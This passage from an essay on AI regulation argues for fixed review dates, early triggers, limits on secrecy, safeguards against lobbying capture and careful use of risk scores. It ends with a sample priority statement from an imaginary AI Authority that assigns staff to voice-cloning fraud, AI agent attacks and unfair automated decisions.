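A fixed review date stops an old ranking from lasting just because nobody has time to reopen it. Britain updates its risk register "at appropriate intervals", which lets officials choose when to review it. A date set in law would let critics prepare evidence and would make a missed review obvious.

AI can change a great deal before a scheduled review, so the regulator also needs triggers, which are events that reopen the ranking early. Triggers could include an attack by AI agents on a hospital, or a test showing that a public model gives real help with biological weapons. The regulator should write them down before any company is in trouble or any newspaper is demanding action.

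Frequent changes to the ranking waste work. If ten people each need three months to learn a new subject, moving them takes two and a half years of staff time. A trigger should therefore require the regulator to reconsider its ranking and publish the result, but not to move anyone automatically. The regulator can keep a few people unassigned to respond to immediate dangers.

### Secrecy, delay, capture and false confidence

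Officials may object that publishing some of this would help attackers, but the regulator can say that a subject is a priority, and why, without releasing sensitive details. A report explaining exactly how a model helped testers break into a power station should stay secret. The exact number of people working on biological weapons risks can also be withheld, since a hostile state might learn something from it. A parliamentary committee with security clearance can read the full version. In the public version, officials should say that something is missing, who has seen it and when they will reconsider releasing it.

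Without limits, secrecy tends to spread. Cremer and Kemp describe how the United States built up unprecedented military secrecy around nuclear weapons. They doubt this secrecy did much to stop the weapons from spreading, but they think it weakened democratic control of the armed forces.

The need to act quickly is a better reason for skipping public consultation than for withholding an explanation. A regulator facing an attack has no time for a citizens' panel, but it can act at once and publish its reasons within, say, 30 days. If it moves staff for longer than six months, it should have to justify the change through the ordinary procedure. People who challenge the ranking should get an answer, but the ranking should stay in force in the meantime. Otherwise, a company could delay an investigation by disputing its priority.

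Consultation can also give more power to those who already have it. Badano describes heavy lobbying of agencies that allocate health money, above all by the pharmaceutical industry. A large AI company can likewise pay people to answer every consultation, while a rejected loan applicant may never hear of one. Choosing a panel by lot helps, because a company can't send its staff to fill the seats. Officials still select the speakers and write the briefing papers, so both sides should be able to see and correct those. When a regulator reads written responses, it should count a thousand copies of one letter as a single argument, though the number of copies may still show how many people care.

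With scores, the danger is that people believe them too readily. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Cremer and Kemp complain that newspapers repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction, although his definition also includes disasters that people survive. They doubt that his method justifies the scientific authority a number suggests.

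A regulator that avoids numbers still makes the same judgements, but nobody can tell if one member means 10% by "unlikely" and another means 0.1%. Giving each risk a range and sorting risks into groups is better than using single scores or a numbered list. The EPA's separate lists are a good model for harms that there is no agreed way to weigh against each other.

### A model priority statement

An imaginary AI Authority with 80 staff, facing the four risks in the table, might publish this:

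> From January 2027 to December 2028, the Authority will give first priority to voice-cloning fraud and attacks by AI agents, with 28 staff each, because it expects a team to prevent the most harm there. It does not rank one above the other, since a small change in the estimated chance of a disaster would reverse their order. Fourteen staff will handle unfair automated decisions, and the Authority will not move them whatever the scores, because applicants are legally entitled to an answer. Two people will monitor dependence on foreign suppliers, and eight remain free for emergencies. A panel of 40 residents, drawn by lot, asked the Authority to count losses to the poorest double, which would have put unfair decisions first. The Authority declined because its founding law requires it to weigh all residents' losses equally. Two of its nine board members disagreed, and their reasons are in the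 annex with all estimates and weights. The Authority will not work on lost jobs, which the labour ministry covers with 12 staff, or on biological weapons, which the health security agency covers with nine. It has told parliament that no public body is responsible for emotional dependence on chatbots. One board member owns shares in a cloud company and did not vote on foreign suppliers. The Authority has withheld its methods for testing hacking ability, but parliament's security committee has read them and will review the decision in January 2028. Anyone may challenge these priorities with evidence, and the Authority will publish a reply within 60 days. The national auditor will check each January whether staff are assigned as stated here. The Authority will publish its next priorities by 1 October 2028, but will reconsider sooner if AI agents interrupt an essential service for more than a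 day, or if reported losses from voice-cloning fraud rise by half within a year.
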